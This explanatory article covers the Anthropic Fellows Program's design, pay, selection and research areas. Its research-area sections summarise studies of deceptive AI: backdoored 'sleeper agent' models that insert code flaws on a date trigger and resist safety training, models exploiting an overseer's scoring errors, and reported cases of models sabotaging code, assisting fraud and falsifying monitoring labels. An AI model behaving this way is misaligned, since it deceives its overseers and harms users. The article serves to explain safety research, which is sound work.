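# The Anthropic Fellows Program: its December 2024 launch and design

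## What Anthropic announced and why

The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a paid fellowship in AI safety research, the technical work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, announced it in December 2024 as a pilot. Between 10 and 15 people from outside the company would do full-time research for six months, with a stipend and mentoring from Anthropic researchers. Applications were due by 20 January 2025, but Anthropic would assess them and make offers as they arrived. Fellows would settle on projects and mentors in March 2025 and start in the middle of that month. Anthropic did not commit to running more cohorts, but said any later ones would start on a rolling basis.

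Anthropic's blog index lists the announcement under December 2024, and the journalist Jeff Rumage also gives December as the launch month (Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*). But a link to the announcement appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, at 11:47 p.m. on 30 November 2024, under the title *Introducing the Anthropic Fellows Program* (2024). A difference in time zones may explain the discrepancy.

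The blog belongs to Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to steer and control powerful future AI systems. The announcement uses "we" and reads as the company's position. It opens with an endorsement from Jan Leike, a potential mentor and the only individual quoted.

### Anthropic and the way into the field

Anthropic, based in San Francisco, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal commitment to a public purpose. It builds and sells large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and employs people to study how such models could go wrong. In a job advert, Anthropic describes its mission as creating "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems".

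Much of this safety research is experimental. In January 2024 the Alignment Science team reported that it had trained language models to act maliciously in secret, and had then been unable to train the deception out of them. In April it found that a simple probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. In October it published tests of how well models could mislead people or quietly sabotage a task.

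A good software engineer already has many of the skills for AI safety research, since the daily work is largely writing code and running experiments. The engineer probably lacks a question worth asking and someone experienced enough to judge whether a result means anything. The engineer also needs money for living expenses and for compute, the rented processing time used to run models.

The existing routes into AI safety research were narrow or slow. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established safety researchers, had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in its summer 2023 cohort, according to its profile *John Hughes*. In the days around Anthropic's post, LessWrong also carried a recommendation to apply for PhDs, which take years, and a call for applications to a different safety fellowship.

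### The argument for a program

Anthropic began its case for the program with a shortage of researchers, writing that it had made "significant strides" in safety research but that the challenges ahead required "a broader pool of researchers". The claim is plausible, but the company gave no figures to support it, such as an estimate of the field's size, and did not list questions that nobody had time to work on.

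Anthropic wrote that the pool was too small because many talented researchers and engineers who were interested in AI safety were "unsure how to pivot into the field". This too is an assertion, though Anthropic's staff had worked with such people and were in a position to know. The reason matters because it determines what would help. Mentoring helps people who do not know where to begin, and a stipend helps those who cannot afford months without a salary. If the real obstacle were a lack of jobs afterwards, training more people would mostly increase competition for those jobs. Anthropic offered mentoring and a stipend, and said it did not guarantee anyone a full-time job.

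For the next step Anthropic did offer evidence. In the previous year, it wrote, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, many of which had appeared at top venues. It named three:

- *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, about whether a dispute between two models helps a judge pick the right answer
- *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, about written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer
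- *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, about using models that handle both images and text to supply the training signal for other systems

Anthropic's footnotes use an asterisk to mark work connected with earlier outside collaborations. Twelve different titles have one, which partly supports the claim of "about a dozen". Four of the twelve deal with attacks on models and defenses against misuse or sabotage, and three with model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a harmful trait in order to study it. None of the marked titles deals with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, although the new program would also cover that area.

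However, Anthropic listed only successes. It did not say how many collaborations had produced no results, or what the same mentors would have produced alone in the same time. Publication at a good conference is decent evidence that the work was sound, but much weaker evidence that supporting newcomers had "sped up" progress, because that claim depends on a comparison Anthropic did not make.

Anthropic concluded that funding and mentoring more people would produce more such work. This was an extrapolation from earlier collaborators who had already found their way to Anthropic's researchers, which took initiative and some luck. The program would instead recruit by open application and consider people "regardless of their level of previous experience". Nobody could know in late 2024 whether the results would carry over to people recruited this way, which is a good reason to run a small pilot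 first.

Anthropic also justified the program by saying that safe AI development needs "a diversity of perspectives". It encouraged newcomers to the field and people from groups underrepresented in technology to apply, but gave no example of a project that an outsider's perspective had improved.

### One earlier collaboration: the debate paper

One such collaboration produced the first paper on Anthropic's list, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The paper is about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. It tests a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, to have two AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth by following the dispute.

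Four of the ten authors, including Akbir Khan, were at University College London. John Hughes, an engineer at the Cambridge company Speechmatics, and Dan Valentine came through MATS. The other four (Kshitij Sachan, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez) listed Anthropic as an affiliation. Khan led the project, Hughes ran the experiments with language models and Valentine ran those with people. Radhakrishnan, Bowman and Perez advised, and Perez, who was Hughes's mentor at MATS, also contributed a large share of the experimental ideas. People from outside Anthropic thus did most of the work of running the project while Anthropic's researchers mainly guided it, and the Fellows Program would divide the work in much the same way.

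The judges in the experiment answered reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. In a debate, two copies of a language model with access to the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked each quotation as genuine or unverified so a debater could not simply invent a passage.

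A judge might do better with any kind of help, so the researchers needed a comparison. They used "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one answer and responded to questions. Its assigned answer was wrong half the time, and the judge did not know when. They also measured judges' accuracy when they saw only the question and the two answers, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

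| Judges | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, which is a natural ceiling for the model judges. Debate therefore closed roughly three fifths of the gap between knowing nothing and having the text. Among human judges, the advantage of debate over consultancy was clear when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and marginal when they could ask questions (p = 0.048). The researchers were surprised that these questions did not make debate more accurate.

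The "more persuasive" in the title refers to a second experiment, in which Khan and colleagues made debaters more convincing, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most persuasive. Judges of debates then became more accurate, because the extra skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped its opponent. In consultancy, judges became less accurate, because a more persuasive consultant was better at convincing them of the wrong answer and had no opponent to challenge it.

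It is less certain how widely these results apply. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the story, whereas a future system might also reason better than its supervisor. The models had received training that tends to make them honest, so the results may not hold for a deceptive model. The method also relied on verified quotations, which have no obvious equivalent in many subjects.

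The project also gives an idea of what an outsider needed. The researchers recruited 30 human judges and kept 21 after training and a test, and the judging took more than a thousand hours. Their acknowledgements list eight sources of funding or model access, including a British research council and OpenAI's program for academics. According to the grant record *Akbir Khan*, Khan received $55,000 in October 2023 to pay for compute for this line of work. Fellows would instead have a stipend and a shared research budget from one source. They would also work with models that people outside Anthropic could use, as the debate team largely had.

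Anthropic said in the announcement that several of its staff "originally started out as collaborators" from outside. Its list of 14 potential mentors includes Akbir Khan. According to Khan's MATS profile, Khan is a member of Anthropic's technical staff and a PhD candidate at University College London, whose work on debate won a best paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. Khan was the paper's first author and was outside Anthropic when it came out in February 2024. About ten months later, Anthropic listed Khan as a potential mentor.

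Khan had already been a doctoral student in machine learning with a grant, so Hughes is a closer example of the fellows Anthropic hoped to attract. According to MATS, Hughes went from a job as a machine-learning engineer to its summer 2023 cohort, then did contract work with Anthropic on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards, and on why models pretend to share their trainers' aims. Anthropic then hired Hughes as a researcher. The program was meant to make this kind of career change easier, though Hughes too had already worked in machine learning.

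### Faster research and more researchers

Anthropic gave the program two aims, to "accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent". One person often serves both. Hughes, for example, helped produce a prize-winning paper on a problem Anthropic cared about, and the field gained a researcher. But running a program also involves choices that serve one aim better than the other.

Anthropic said the program was focused on "mid-career technical professionals" and that it was "just as interested" in people new to safety. This leaned towards applicants such as engineers who would otherwise have stayed in ordinary software. Such an engineer adds more to the pool of safety researchers than someone with a doctorate and several publications, though the latter will probably finish a paper sooner. Anthropic also wanted every fellow to be first or joint first author of a research paper by the end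 of the six months. That target is demanding for a beginner, and a selector who took it seriously would tend to favour applicants who had already published.

Mentors would lead the projects and suggest ideas for them. According to Anthropic's later advert for someone to run the program, the program lead collects proposals from the company's researchers, helps select the best and then matches fellows to them. This is an efficient way to pursue Anthropic's own agenda, and it spares newcomers months on a hopeless idea. But it gives them less practice in choosing a problem, which independent researchers have to do for themselves. It is also slightly at odds with the wish for diverse perspectives, since the outsiders arrive after Anthropic's staff have chosen which projects to offer.

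In the same advert, Anthropic wrote that the fellowship and similar programs had recently led to a majority of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. That is an excellent result for the company's own priorities. The effect on the size of the field is harder to judge, because a count of hires combines people who came from unrelated jobs with people who would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere, such as at a university. Only the first group adds to the number of safety researchers.

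Anthropic's wording has since moved towards recruitment. In 2024 it asked for people excited about doing safety research full-time "including after the Fellowship", wherever that might be. A later posting asks for people who would also be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic. The talent aim has also broadened. In the later description in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, the purpose is to "foster AI research and engineering talent", which covers people who make AI systems more capable as well as those who try to make them safe.

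## Pay, research budget and employment terms

For its first cohort, Anthropic offered each fellow a stipend of $2,100 a week and access to benefits, in exchange for 40 hours of research a week over six months. The stipend equals $52.50 an hour, or about $109,000 over a full year. People with other commitments, such as coursework, could take part if they had 40 hours a week for research.

Fellows would not be Anthropic employees and would not work from its offices. Those in the San Francisco Bay Area or London could use workspaces shared with other AI safety researchers, and Anthropic promised regular opportunities to visit its San Francisco or London offices. Sharing a workspace would help fellows meet people from other organizations, which is useful if Anthropic does not offer them a job afterwards. Fellows and mentors would have weekly meetings and a Slack group, but fellows could not walk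 over to a mentor's desk for help with a broken experiment.

Anthropic would not employ the fellows itself, and in 2024 it did not say who would. Its US posting for the October 2025 cohort listed a "third-party talent partner" as the employer. Such a firm, known as an employer of record, handles the contract, payroll and taxes while another company directs the work. The benefits included medical, dental and vision insurance and a 401(k), the standard American workplace pension. The insurance matters a lot to anyone in the US who leaves a job to become a fellow, because most working-age Americans get theirs through an employer. The terms did not include shares in Anthropic, which can make up much of an employee's pay at a fast-growing AI company.

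### What the pilot would cost

Over six months (26 weeks), the stipend came to $54,600 per fellow. Anthropic also planned to spend about $10,000 per fellow per month on research, or about $60,000 over the six months. The total was about $114,600 per fellow, or about $1.15 million to $1.72 million for a cohort of 10 to 15.

These sums leave out benefits, workspaces, administration and the mentors' time, for which Anthropic gave no figures. The mentors' time may well be the most expensive of these. If a mentor spent two hours a week on each fellow, mentoring the cohort would take 520 to 780 hours, or 13 to 20 weeks of one researcher's full-time work. Anthropic could easily have paid stipends to more fellows, but finding experienced researchers to supervise them would have been harder.

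### A shared research budget

Fellows would "collectively have access" to the research money, so the $10,000 a month was an average and not a personal allowance. The money covered compute, human data (the work of people who label examples or judge a model's answers) and other research spending.

Sharing the money helps because research projects have very different costs. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the more than 1,000 hours of human judging for the debate paper would cost over $20,000, more than twice the monthly average per fellow. Someone testing how a model responds to a few hundred prompts might spend almost nothing. A cohort of 12 fellows would have $120,000 a month. If eight of them spent $4,000 each, the other four could spend $22,000 each.

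Costs also vary over the life of a project. A fellow might spend the first month reading and writing code, then need a lot of compute for the main experiment. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for a high-end AI chip, $10,000 pays for 4,000 hours, or about five chips running continuously for a month. That is enough to retrain a modest model for an experiment, but far too little to train a leading one from scratch.

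The drawback is that somebody has to decide whose experiment deserves the extra money. Anthropic did not explain who would decide, or whether unspent money would carry over to the next month.

### Public models only

Under the 2024 terms, every project had to use "publicly available APIs and open-source models". A public API lets anyone pay to send requests to a company's model over the internet. This is enough for testing whether a model gives dangerous answers or for using one model to judge another, but the researcher sees only the model's output. Anyone can download an open-source model, so a researcher can also read its internal activity and retrain it. A fellow working on interpretability would therefore need an open-source model for most projects.

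The main advantage of this rule is that people outside Anthropic can repeat the work. If a fellow finds that a safeguard fails on an open-source model, a university researcher can download the same model and check. Experiments run through an API can't be repeated once the company withdraws the model. The rule also spared Anthropic from giving temporary outsiders access to its most sensitive systems, which was probably part of the motive, although Anthropic did not give a reason.

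Fellows could not study unreleased models or Anthropic's own training methods. In Anthropic's earlier experiments with secretly malicious models, for example, its researchers had to retrain the models and read their internal activity. A fellow could do both with an open-source model but not with Claude. The best open-source models were also generally weaker than the best commercial ones, so a fellow might find a problem but be unable to check whether it also occurred in the most capable systems.

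Anthropic later loosened the wording. It still told applicants for October 2025 that fellows "will use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. In its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it wrote that fellows "will primarily use" it. "Primarily" allows exceptions, but Anthropic did not describe them, so it is unclear how many fellows gained access to internal systems.

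### Comparison with MATS

MATS is a natural comparison because its winter cohort, which ran in Berkeley from 6 January to 14 March 2025, began while Anthropic was still accepting applications. MATS offered $12,000 for the 10 weeks and also covered housing and travel. An Anthropic fellow would receive $21,000 over the same period but would have to pay rent. The $9,000 difference comes to $3,900 a month, which is probably more than a small apartment in Berkeley costs. Anthropic's offer was therefore still better financially, though by less than the difference in stipends.

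Anthropic also made a longer initial commitment than MATS. It funded fellows for six months, so they could plan a longer project without writing grant applications in the middle of it. MATS scholars could apply for a four-month extension, which would bring their total to a little over six months, but acceptance depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and on finding outside funding.

MATS provided more organized support. Its staff coached scholars and helped when their research got stuck, and it held seminars or workshops two or three times a week. Anthropic promised mentoring and contact with other fellows but did not mention teaching. MATS also provided computing resources but did not state a sum, so it is unclear which program had the larger research budget per person.

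The Fellows Program and MATS differed less in their mentors. Seven of the 14 potential mentors Anthropic named are also on MATS's list of winter mentors, including Jan Leike, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger. But MATS also had mentors from Google DeepMind, universities and several nonprofits, which gave its scholars a wider choice of research agendas.

Few people could have chosen between the two programs in December 2024. MATS had closed its early application round for summer 2025 on 24 November, about a week before Anthropic's announcement. It expected to open the regular round in January, but applications did not open until 19 March, according to *Apply to MATS 8.0!* (Kidd, 2025). Anthropic's first fellows were due to start before then.

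### How the terms changed

Anthropic kept the original stipend for the October 2025 cohort but guaranteed it for a much shorter time. It then settled on four months and raised the pay.

| Start of cohort | Length | US stipend per week | Equivalent per year | Research funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Six months | $2,100 | $109,000 | About $10,000 a month, shared |
| October 2025 | Two months, with a possible four more | $2,100 | $109,000 | No figure given |
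| May and July 2026 | Four months, with a possible extension | $3,850 | $200,000 | About $15,000 a month for compute |
| January 2027 | Four months | $4,615 (economics and policy) | $240,000 | About $15,000 a month for compute |

The October 2025 terms let Anthropic end collaborations that were going badly. It would decide in mid-December which fellows could continue, and extended fellowships would end in the second half of April. But this moved the risk onto fellows, who could count on only about $18,000 in stipend. Two months is also a short time to learn a new field and show promising results, so fellows had a reason to prefer safe projects over ambitious ones.

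The 2026 terms guaranteed four months, compared with two in October 2025 and six in the pilot. Research funding totaled $60,000 in both the pilot and 2026, as the monthly amount rose from $10,000 to $15,000. The 2026 funding may be somewhat more generous, because Anthropic listed "other research expenses" in addition to compute, whereas the original $10,000 a month covered everything.

A fellow in 2026 cost Anthropic roughly $125,000 for four months, including a stipend of about $65,000, compared with $114,600 for six months in the pilot. The monthly cost rose from about $19,000 to about $31,000. Anthropic did not explain the increase, though competition for people with AI skills is a plausible reason.

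The figure for January 2027 is less certain because it comes from a Russian-language job site's copy of an Anthropic posting for economics and policy fellows. Anthropic confirms the length and compute budget for January on its page for the safety program, but refers applicants to the job description for the stipend. Safety fellows probably get the same amount, because in June 2026 Rumage reported a single stipend of $3,850 across all the program's tracks, including economics and policy.

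Anthropic has sometimes offered British fellows less than American ones. Its UK posting for October 2025 offered £1,300 a week, or £62 for every $100 that an American fellow received. That figure fell to £60 for the 2026 cohorts, then rose to £75 in the economics and policy posting for January 2027. A pound was worth about $1.35 in the summer of 2025, so £62 was about $84. At the same exchange rate, £75 is about $101, which removes the gap.

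Anthropic made the working arrangements more flexible for the 2026 cohorts by accepting remote fellows anywhere in the United States, Britain or Canada. It kept shared workspaces in London and Berkeley and said mentors would visit them. Constellation, its recruiting partner, ran the Berkeley workspace. The economics and policy posting for January 2027 lists only one workspace, in San Francisco.

MATS raised its stipend too, but more slowly. In early 2026 it still paid $1,200 a week, or $14,400 for 12 weeks, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For summer 2026 it offered $15,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,250 a week, about a third of what Anthropic was paying at the time. In winter 2027 MATS will pay $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Its research funding has roughly caught up with Anthropic's, with up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical projects, but Anthropic still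 pays researchers much more.

### Was the pay enough for mid-career professionals?

The original stipend fits poorly with the program's stated focus on mid-career technical professionals. An annual rate of $109,000 is generous for a doctoral student or recent graduate, but many experienced software engineers in San Francisco earn far more. An engineer on a salary of $200,000 would give up about $45,000 over six months, and perhaps company shares, with no guarantee of a job at the end. Some would accept this because they cared about AI safety or had savings, but it would be much harder for others, such as those supporting a family.

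The October 2025 terms made the problem worse, because such an engineer would have to leave a permanent job for a fellowship guaranteed for only two months. The 2026 stipend, equivalent to $200,000 a year, mostly solved it. The same engineer would lose no salary during the fellowship, but would still not know what came afterwards.

In autumn 2026 Anthropic opened applications for a separate program for more senior people, the Anthropic Residency. It is aimed at professors in quantitative fields, founders of technology companies and senior engineers who want to move into AI safety. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. The British version, which Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026) dates to 28 October, pays £265,000 to £375,000. A resident would thus receive $175,000 to $250,000 for six months' work, at least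 three times what a fellow in the pilot received.

Anthropic had used the name before, in an undated job posting titled *Resident* that offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of mentored research in machine learning. The new version is shorter and mostly for people who have already led ambitious technical work, though not necessarily in machine learning. It includes time for self-study, and Anthropic prefers residents to work from its San Francisco offices.

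Anthropic said it opened the Residency because, as AI models improve, research depends more on choosing the right problems, which senior people are often good at. It also described the salary as "compensation that reflects seniority", which suggests that it did not expect to attract these people on a fellow's stipend. However, the Residency does not prove that low pay had kept senior people away from the fellowship.

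Residents also have a dedicated compute budget and work with "frontier models", meaning the most capable ones. Anthropic does not specify whether these include unreleased models. Another Anthropic posting from autumn 2026, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, has clearer terms. It is for experts in subjects such as philosophy, economics and law, who receive $100,000 to $167,000 for four months. They can use Anthropic's internal tools for evaluating models, even though an outside firm employs them. Working for another employer therefore doesn't in itself prevent someone from using Anthropic's internal systems, and the company could have given its first safety fellows more access.

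## How fellows were chosen and matched to projects

Applicants to the pilot needed a strong technical background in computer science, machine learning or a related field, and strong Python programming skills. They also needed permission to work in the US or Britain, and had to be able to work full-time from Berkeley or London. Anthropic accepted people who expected to get a work permit before the program started, and said it might take fellows in other places case by case.

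The work permit rule probably kept out many capable people, since an engineer in Bangalore or Warsaw would usually need an employer to sponsor a visa. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic said it could not sponsor visas, but it accepted foreign students at American universities whose visas allowed a period of full-time work, and it let people in Canada take part remotely.

### Newcomers and credentials

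Anthropic aimed the pilot at mid-career professionals but said that people new to AI safety were equally welcome. It would judge applicants on "technical excellence" and "research potential". Applicants could show technical excellence through work in machine learning, software engineering or AI research, outstanding performance such as "education from a top program" or competition awards, or important open-source or other technical projects. For research potential, Anthropic would look for previous research experience, fast and capable programming, and clear writing and speaking.

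An engineer who had spent ten years building payment systems could qualify through work experience or open-source code, even without the degree from a top program or the earlier research typical of a doctoral student in machine learning. Anthropic encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet every criterion. But it did not say how much each criterion counted, and between two equally good programmers, the one with research experience would have the stronger application.

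The selection criteria are easier to reconcile with the welcome to newcomers if "new to the field" means new to AI safety rather than new to research. Anthropic expected newcomers to show "exceptional technical ability", so it was not offering places to beginners in general.

Anthropic later relaxed the criteria. In its posting for October 2025, it no longer mentioned top programs or awards. It told applicants they needed no formal qualifications and no experience in AI safety or machine learning, and it added mathematics and physics to the list of suitable backgrounds. By late 2026, it was telling applicants that it cared "much more about your ability to execute on research than your credentials".

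The audience may also have become younger. In September 2026 the University of Southern California's engineering school recommended the program to recent graduates and students about to graduate, rather than to mid-career professionals, and listed Python as the main technical requirement (USC Viterbi, 2026). The school was advertising to its own students, so this is weak evidence of whom Anthropic preferred.

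### The interviews

Anthropic did not describe its interviews in the 2024 announcement. Its earliest detailed account is in the postings for October 2025, so it documents that later cohort and not the pilot. Anthropic listed these stages:

| Stage | Length | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| References | Written feedback, then calls | What the applicant is like to work with |
| Coding screen | 90 minutes | Writing Python and adapting it to new requirements |
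| Coding interview | 55 minutes | Programming, with no machine learning |
| Research discussion | 15 minutes | Coming up with research ideas and approaches |
| Take-home project | 5 hours, plus a 30-minute review | Technical and analytical ability on a research task |

An applicant who completed every stage would spend a little over eight hours on tests and interviews. Each stage had a firm cut-off date, and successful applicants had a week to accept an offer, though they could ask for longer.

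Anthropic screened applicants with an automated coding test. It conceded that most such tests are "pretty bad" but thought this one was unusually good, because it involved ordinary programming and gave no advantage to people who had memorized standard algorithms. The coding interview left out machine learning, which was fair to engineers from other fields.

Anthropic collected written feedback from references as early as the coding screen, and called the references during the final interviews. A former manager's opinion is useful when an applicant has no publications to judge. But asking this early meant that applicants with jobs might have to tell colleagues they were thinking of leaving long before they knew whether they had a place. Anthropic may have since changed this for at least part of the program. In the economics and policy posting for January 2027, it wrote only that it might ask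 for references later in the process.

The pilot's interviews were probably much the same. In *I failed my Anthropic interview*, an anonymous blogger who writes as "Fail. Learn. Repeat." described applying for a research fellowship at Anthropic. The post is dated 12 February 2025, about three weeks after the pilot's deadline, and describes all the stages in the table plus a one-hour interview about the company's culture.

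The coding screen had four levels, and each new level required changes to the earlier code. The blogger finished with two minutes to spare, but needed only about 35 minutes when repeating the test later that year. The research discussion went worse. The interviewer, whom the blogger called the head of alignment, asked two open-ended questions that required some experience using language models and a little imagination. The blogger was silent for about three minutes on the first question, but thought of plenty of ideas afterwards. About an hour after the call, the blogger's references received a message that Anthropic no longer needed to speak to them, and the recruiter canceled the remaining stages the next day.

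In this case, a 15-minute conversation ended an application that had passed two rounds of coding. That seems like a lot of weight to give such a short test, especially when mentors suggest the projects. The test also favors people who think quickly over people who need a day to think, although a fellow has months. There is still a reason for it, because experiments often fail and a fellow who meets a mentor once a week has to decide what to try next between meetings.

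The take-home project was much closer to the job. Candidates had to investigate a model through Anthropic's API without seeing its internals, using existing research as a starting point, and present their findings. Fellows limited to public models would do a good deal of this kind of work. The blogger received a link to the project by accident, after the rejection.

### Constellation

By 2026 Anthropic had handed much of this process to Constellation, a Berkeley research center that hosts people working on AI safety. According to Anthropic, Constellation managed the applications and interviews for the May and July 2026 cohorts, and people applied through Constellation's website.

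Constellation's role became more complicated as Anthropic divided the program into subject tracks called workstreams, some of which were not about safety. Anthropic (2026) explained in July that Constellation supported fellows working on safety and security, while Anthropic supported those working on making AI more capable. Everyone still applied through the same website, but Anthropic planned to separate the applications. It did not say whether Constellation or Anthropic's own researchers made the final decisions.

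### Matching fellows with mentors

Anthropic chose fellows before matching them to projects, so they accepted a place without knowing what they would work on or with whom. In the pilot, matching was due just before the start date. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic scheduled it for the first week of a fellowship guaranteed for only two months, with several sessions to discuss projects and some follow-up conversations.

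Anthropic later said that mentors "pitch" their ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with the mentor. It did not say what happens when several fellows want the same project.

After matching, the weekly meetings and Slack discussions would begin. The 14 potential mentors named by Anthropic came to roughly one per fellow, if all of them took part. The mentors had varied interests:

- Ethan Perez has a background in machine learning and, according to Anthropic, now leads the Alignment Science team.
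- Evan Hubinger came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the long-term risks of AI, and leads Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team.
- Samuel Marks had studied how language models represent truth internally.
- Kyle Fish works on AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

Ten of the 14 were also on the list for October 2025. Anthropic added five names, including Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, who have mentored fellows in interpretability. Fish was not on that list, although AI welfare was still a research area. Fish was back for the 2026 cohorts. In the July 2026 safety posting, Anthropic still named eight of the original 14.

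### The five research areas

The mentors would lead projects in areas such as scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and AI control, model organisms, interpretability, and AI welfare. Anthropic gave 18 examples of earlier work. Of these, 11 were on robustness and control or on model organisms, three were on AI welfare, two were on scalable oversight, and two were on interpretability.

Scalable oversight, the subject of the debate paper, is hard to study because the systems that would cause the worst problems do not exist yet. One of Anthropic's examples, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), tested a way around this. The researchers chose questions that a language model could answer better than ordinary people but not as well as experts. Ordinary people then tried to answer them by chatting with the model, which was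 often wrong, and the researchers checked their answers against the known correct ones.

On two sets of questions, people with the model did better than the model alone and better than people without it. This was encouraging, though a model that is merely unreliable is easier to work with than one that is trying to mislead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) still counted scalable oversight among the tasks where it is hard to tell whether a solution works.

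Research on adversarial robustness and AI control aims to keep advanced AI systems safe in unfamiliar situations or under attack. It also covers the possibility that a system acts against its overseers' wishes.

Researchers use model organisms to learn how a model might develop harmful aims and whether those aims can be removed. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic paper by Hubinger and colleagues, described secretly malicious models. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove this behavior, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on examples that provoked the bad behavior could make matters worse by teaching them to recognize their trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time.

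Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately built deception into their models, so they showed that safety training can fail to remove it, but not that it arises by itself. Researchers have since found misconduct in models that nobody had set up as model organisms. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* listed case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels used for monitoring AI.

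Another difficulty for interpretability researchers is that the individual parts of a model rarely have a clear meaning. A single artificial neuron, one of the model's small units, may respond to several unrelated subjects. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues looked for more meaningful units in a very small language model. They trained a second network to express each pattern of neuron activity as a weighted sum of "features", with nearly all weights equal to zero. From 512 neurons they obtained more than 4,000 features, many of which corresponded to something recognizable, such as DNA sequences, legal language or Hebrew text. Human raters found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

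It was unclear whether this would work in a model large enough to be useful. Researchers can now trace some of the steps larger models take to reach an answer, and fellows have released tools for doing so, but Anthropic describes the resulting picture as partial.

AI welfare is the most speculative of the five areas. Anthropic wanted to understand it better and to develop tests and "mitigations" (ways to reduce any harm to the systems). A model's answers about how it feels are weak evidence, because it learned from human writing and may repeat what people say about their feelings. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues asked whether models have any knowledge of themselves that they did not get from their training data.

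The researchers trained one model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations, then trained a second model to predict the first model's behavior from examples of that behavior. The first model was better at predicting itself, which suggests that it had some information about itself that the second model could not learn from the examples. This worked only on simple tasks, and a model's ability to predict its own answers does not show that it has feelings. Whether any AI system has morally important interests is still unknown. Anthropic continues to list the subject, now as "model welfare", among its mentors' research areas.

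The announcement's opening paragraph also mentioned "Dangerous Capability Evaluations", which test whether a model could do something seriously harmful, but the list of areas doesn't include them. Anthropic may have considered them part of robustness and control, since *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models*, one of the examples for that area, covers similar tests. An applicant who wanted to work on such tests would have had to ask Anthropic about them.

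### The January 2025 recommendations

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) came out on 10 January, ten days before the pilot's deadline, and gave applicants a longer list of research questions. To compile it, Anthropic asked members of the Alignment Science team to describe problems they thought important, then sorted the answers into categories.

The first category is capability evaluation. Anthropic wrote that models quickly reach the top scores on many difficult tests, which then stop being informative, while the models' real-world effect is often smaller than one would expect from the scores. It wanted better tests of skills such as doing original research or completing long tasks alone, with human results for comparison. For dangerous subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons, it thought testing belonged in secure laboratories, in coordination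 with governments. That may be why Anthropic did not list dangerous capability evaluations separately for outside fellows, though it never gave a reason.

Anthropic also added the evaluation of alignment, which concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. For example, it asked what evidence would justify widely releasing a model that is capable of great harm but behaves well in the laboratory. To understand why models behave as they do, Anthropic wanted to know how far a model's apparent personality affects what it does in new situations, and when its written reasoning accurately describes how it reached an answer.

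Two more topics did not fit elsewhere. One was how to make a model forget dangerous information, since people could still recover much of what earlier methods had supposedly removed. The other was the risk that many AI systems working together could coordinate badly and cause harm, even if each is safe alone. There was no section on AI welfare.

The post also explained scalable oversight more precisely than the announcement had. A human overseer gives an answer a score, R, which may differ from the score it deserves, R*. If a model can predict the overseer's mistakes, R − R*, well enough, training it to increase R can teach it to exploit them. Anthropic compared this to a student who works out which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct.

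One response is to improve R with the help of AI assistants, then repeat the process with the better score. Another is to keep the flawed score and hope that a strong model learns the intended task anyway. Collin Burns and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 with supervision from the much weaker GPT-2. Anthropic was also interested in internal signs of whether a model believes its own answer, which could help even when the overseer cannot judge that answer.

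The post slightly strengthens Anthropic's case for more researchers by naming neglected questions. Anthropic wrote that it would like to see progress on many of these problems but did not "have the capacity to invest in" them.

However, Anthropic warned that this was not a list of subjects it was researching or supporting research on, so applicants to the pilot could not assume that a mentor would supervise a project on forgetting or on groups of AI systems. By the summer Anthropic was less careful about the distinction, and in its posting for October 2025 it directed applicants to the same post for "representative projects" in the fellowship's five areas.

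## What fellows produced and where they went

Anthropic wanted every fellow in the pilot to become first or joint first author of an AI safety paper. In later postings, it does not say how many did, but it gives looser measures of research output and figures on how many fellows it hired.

| Where Anthropic gave the figures | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Program page for May and July 2026 | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% of the first cohort joined |
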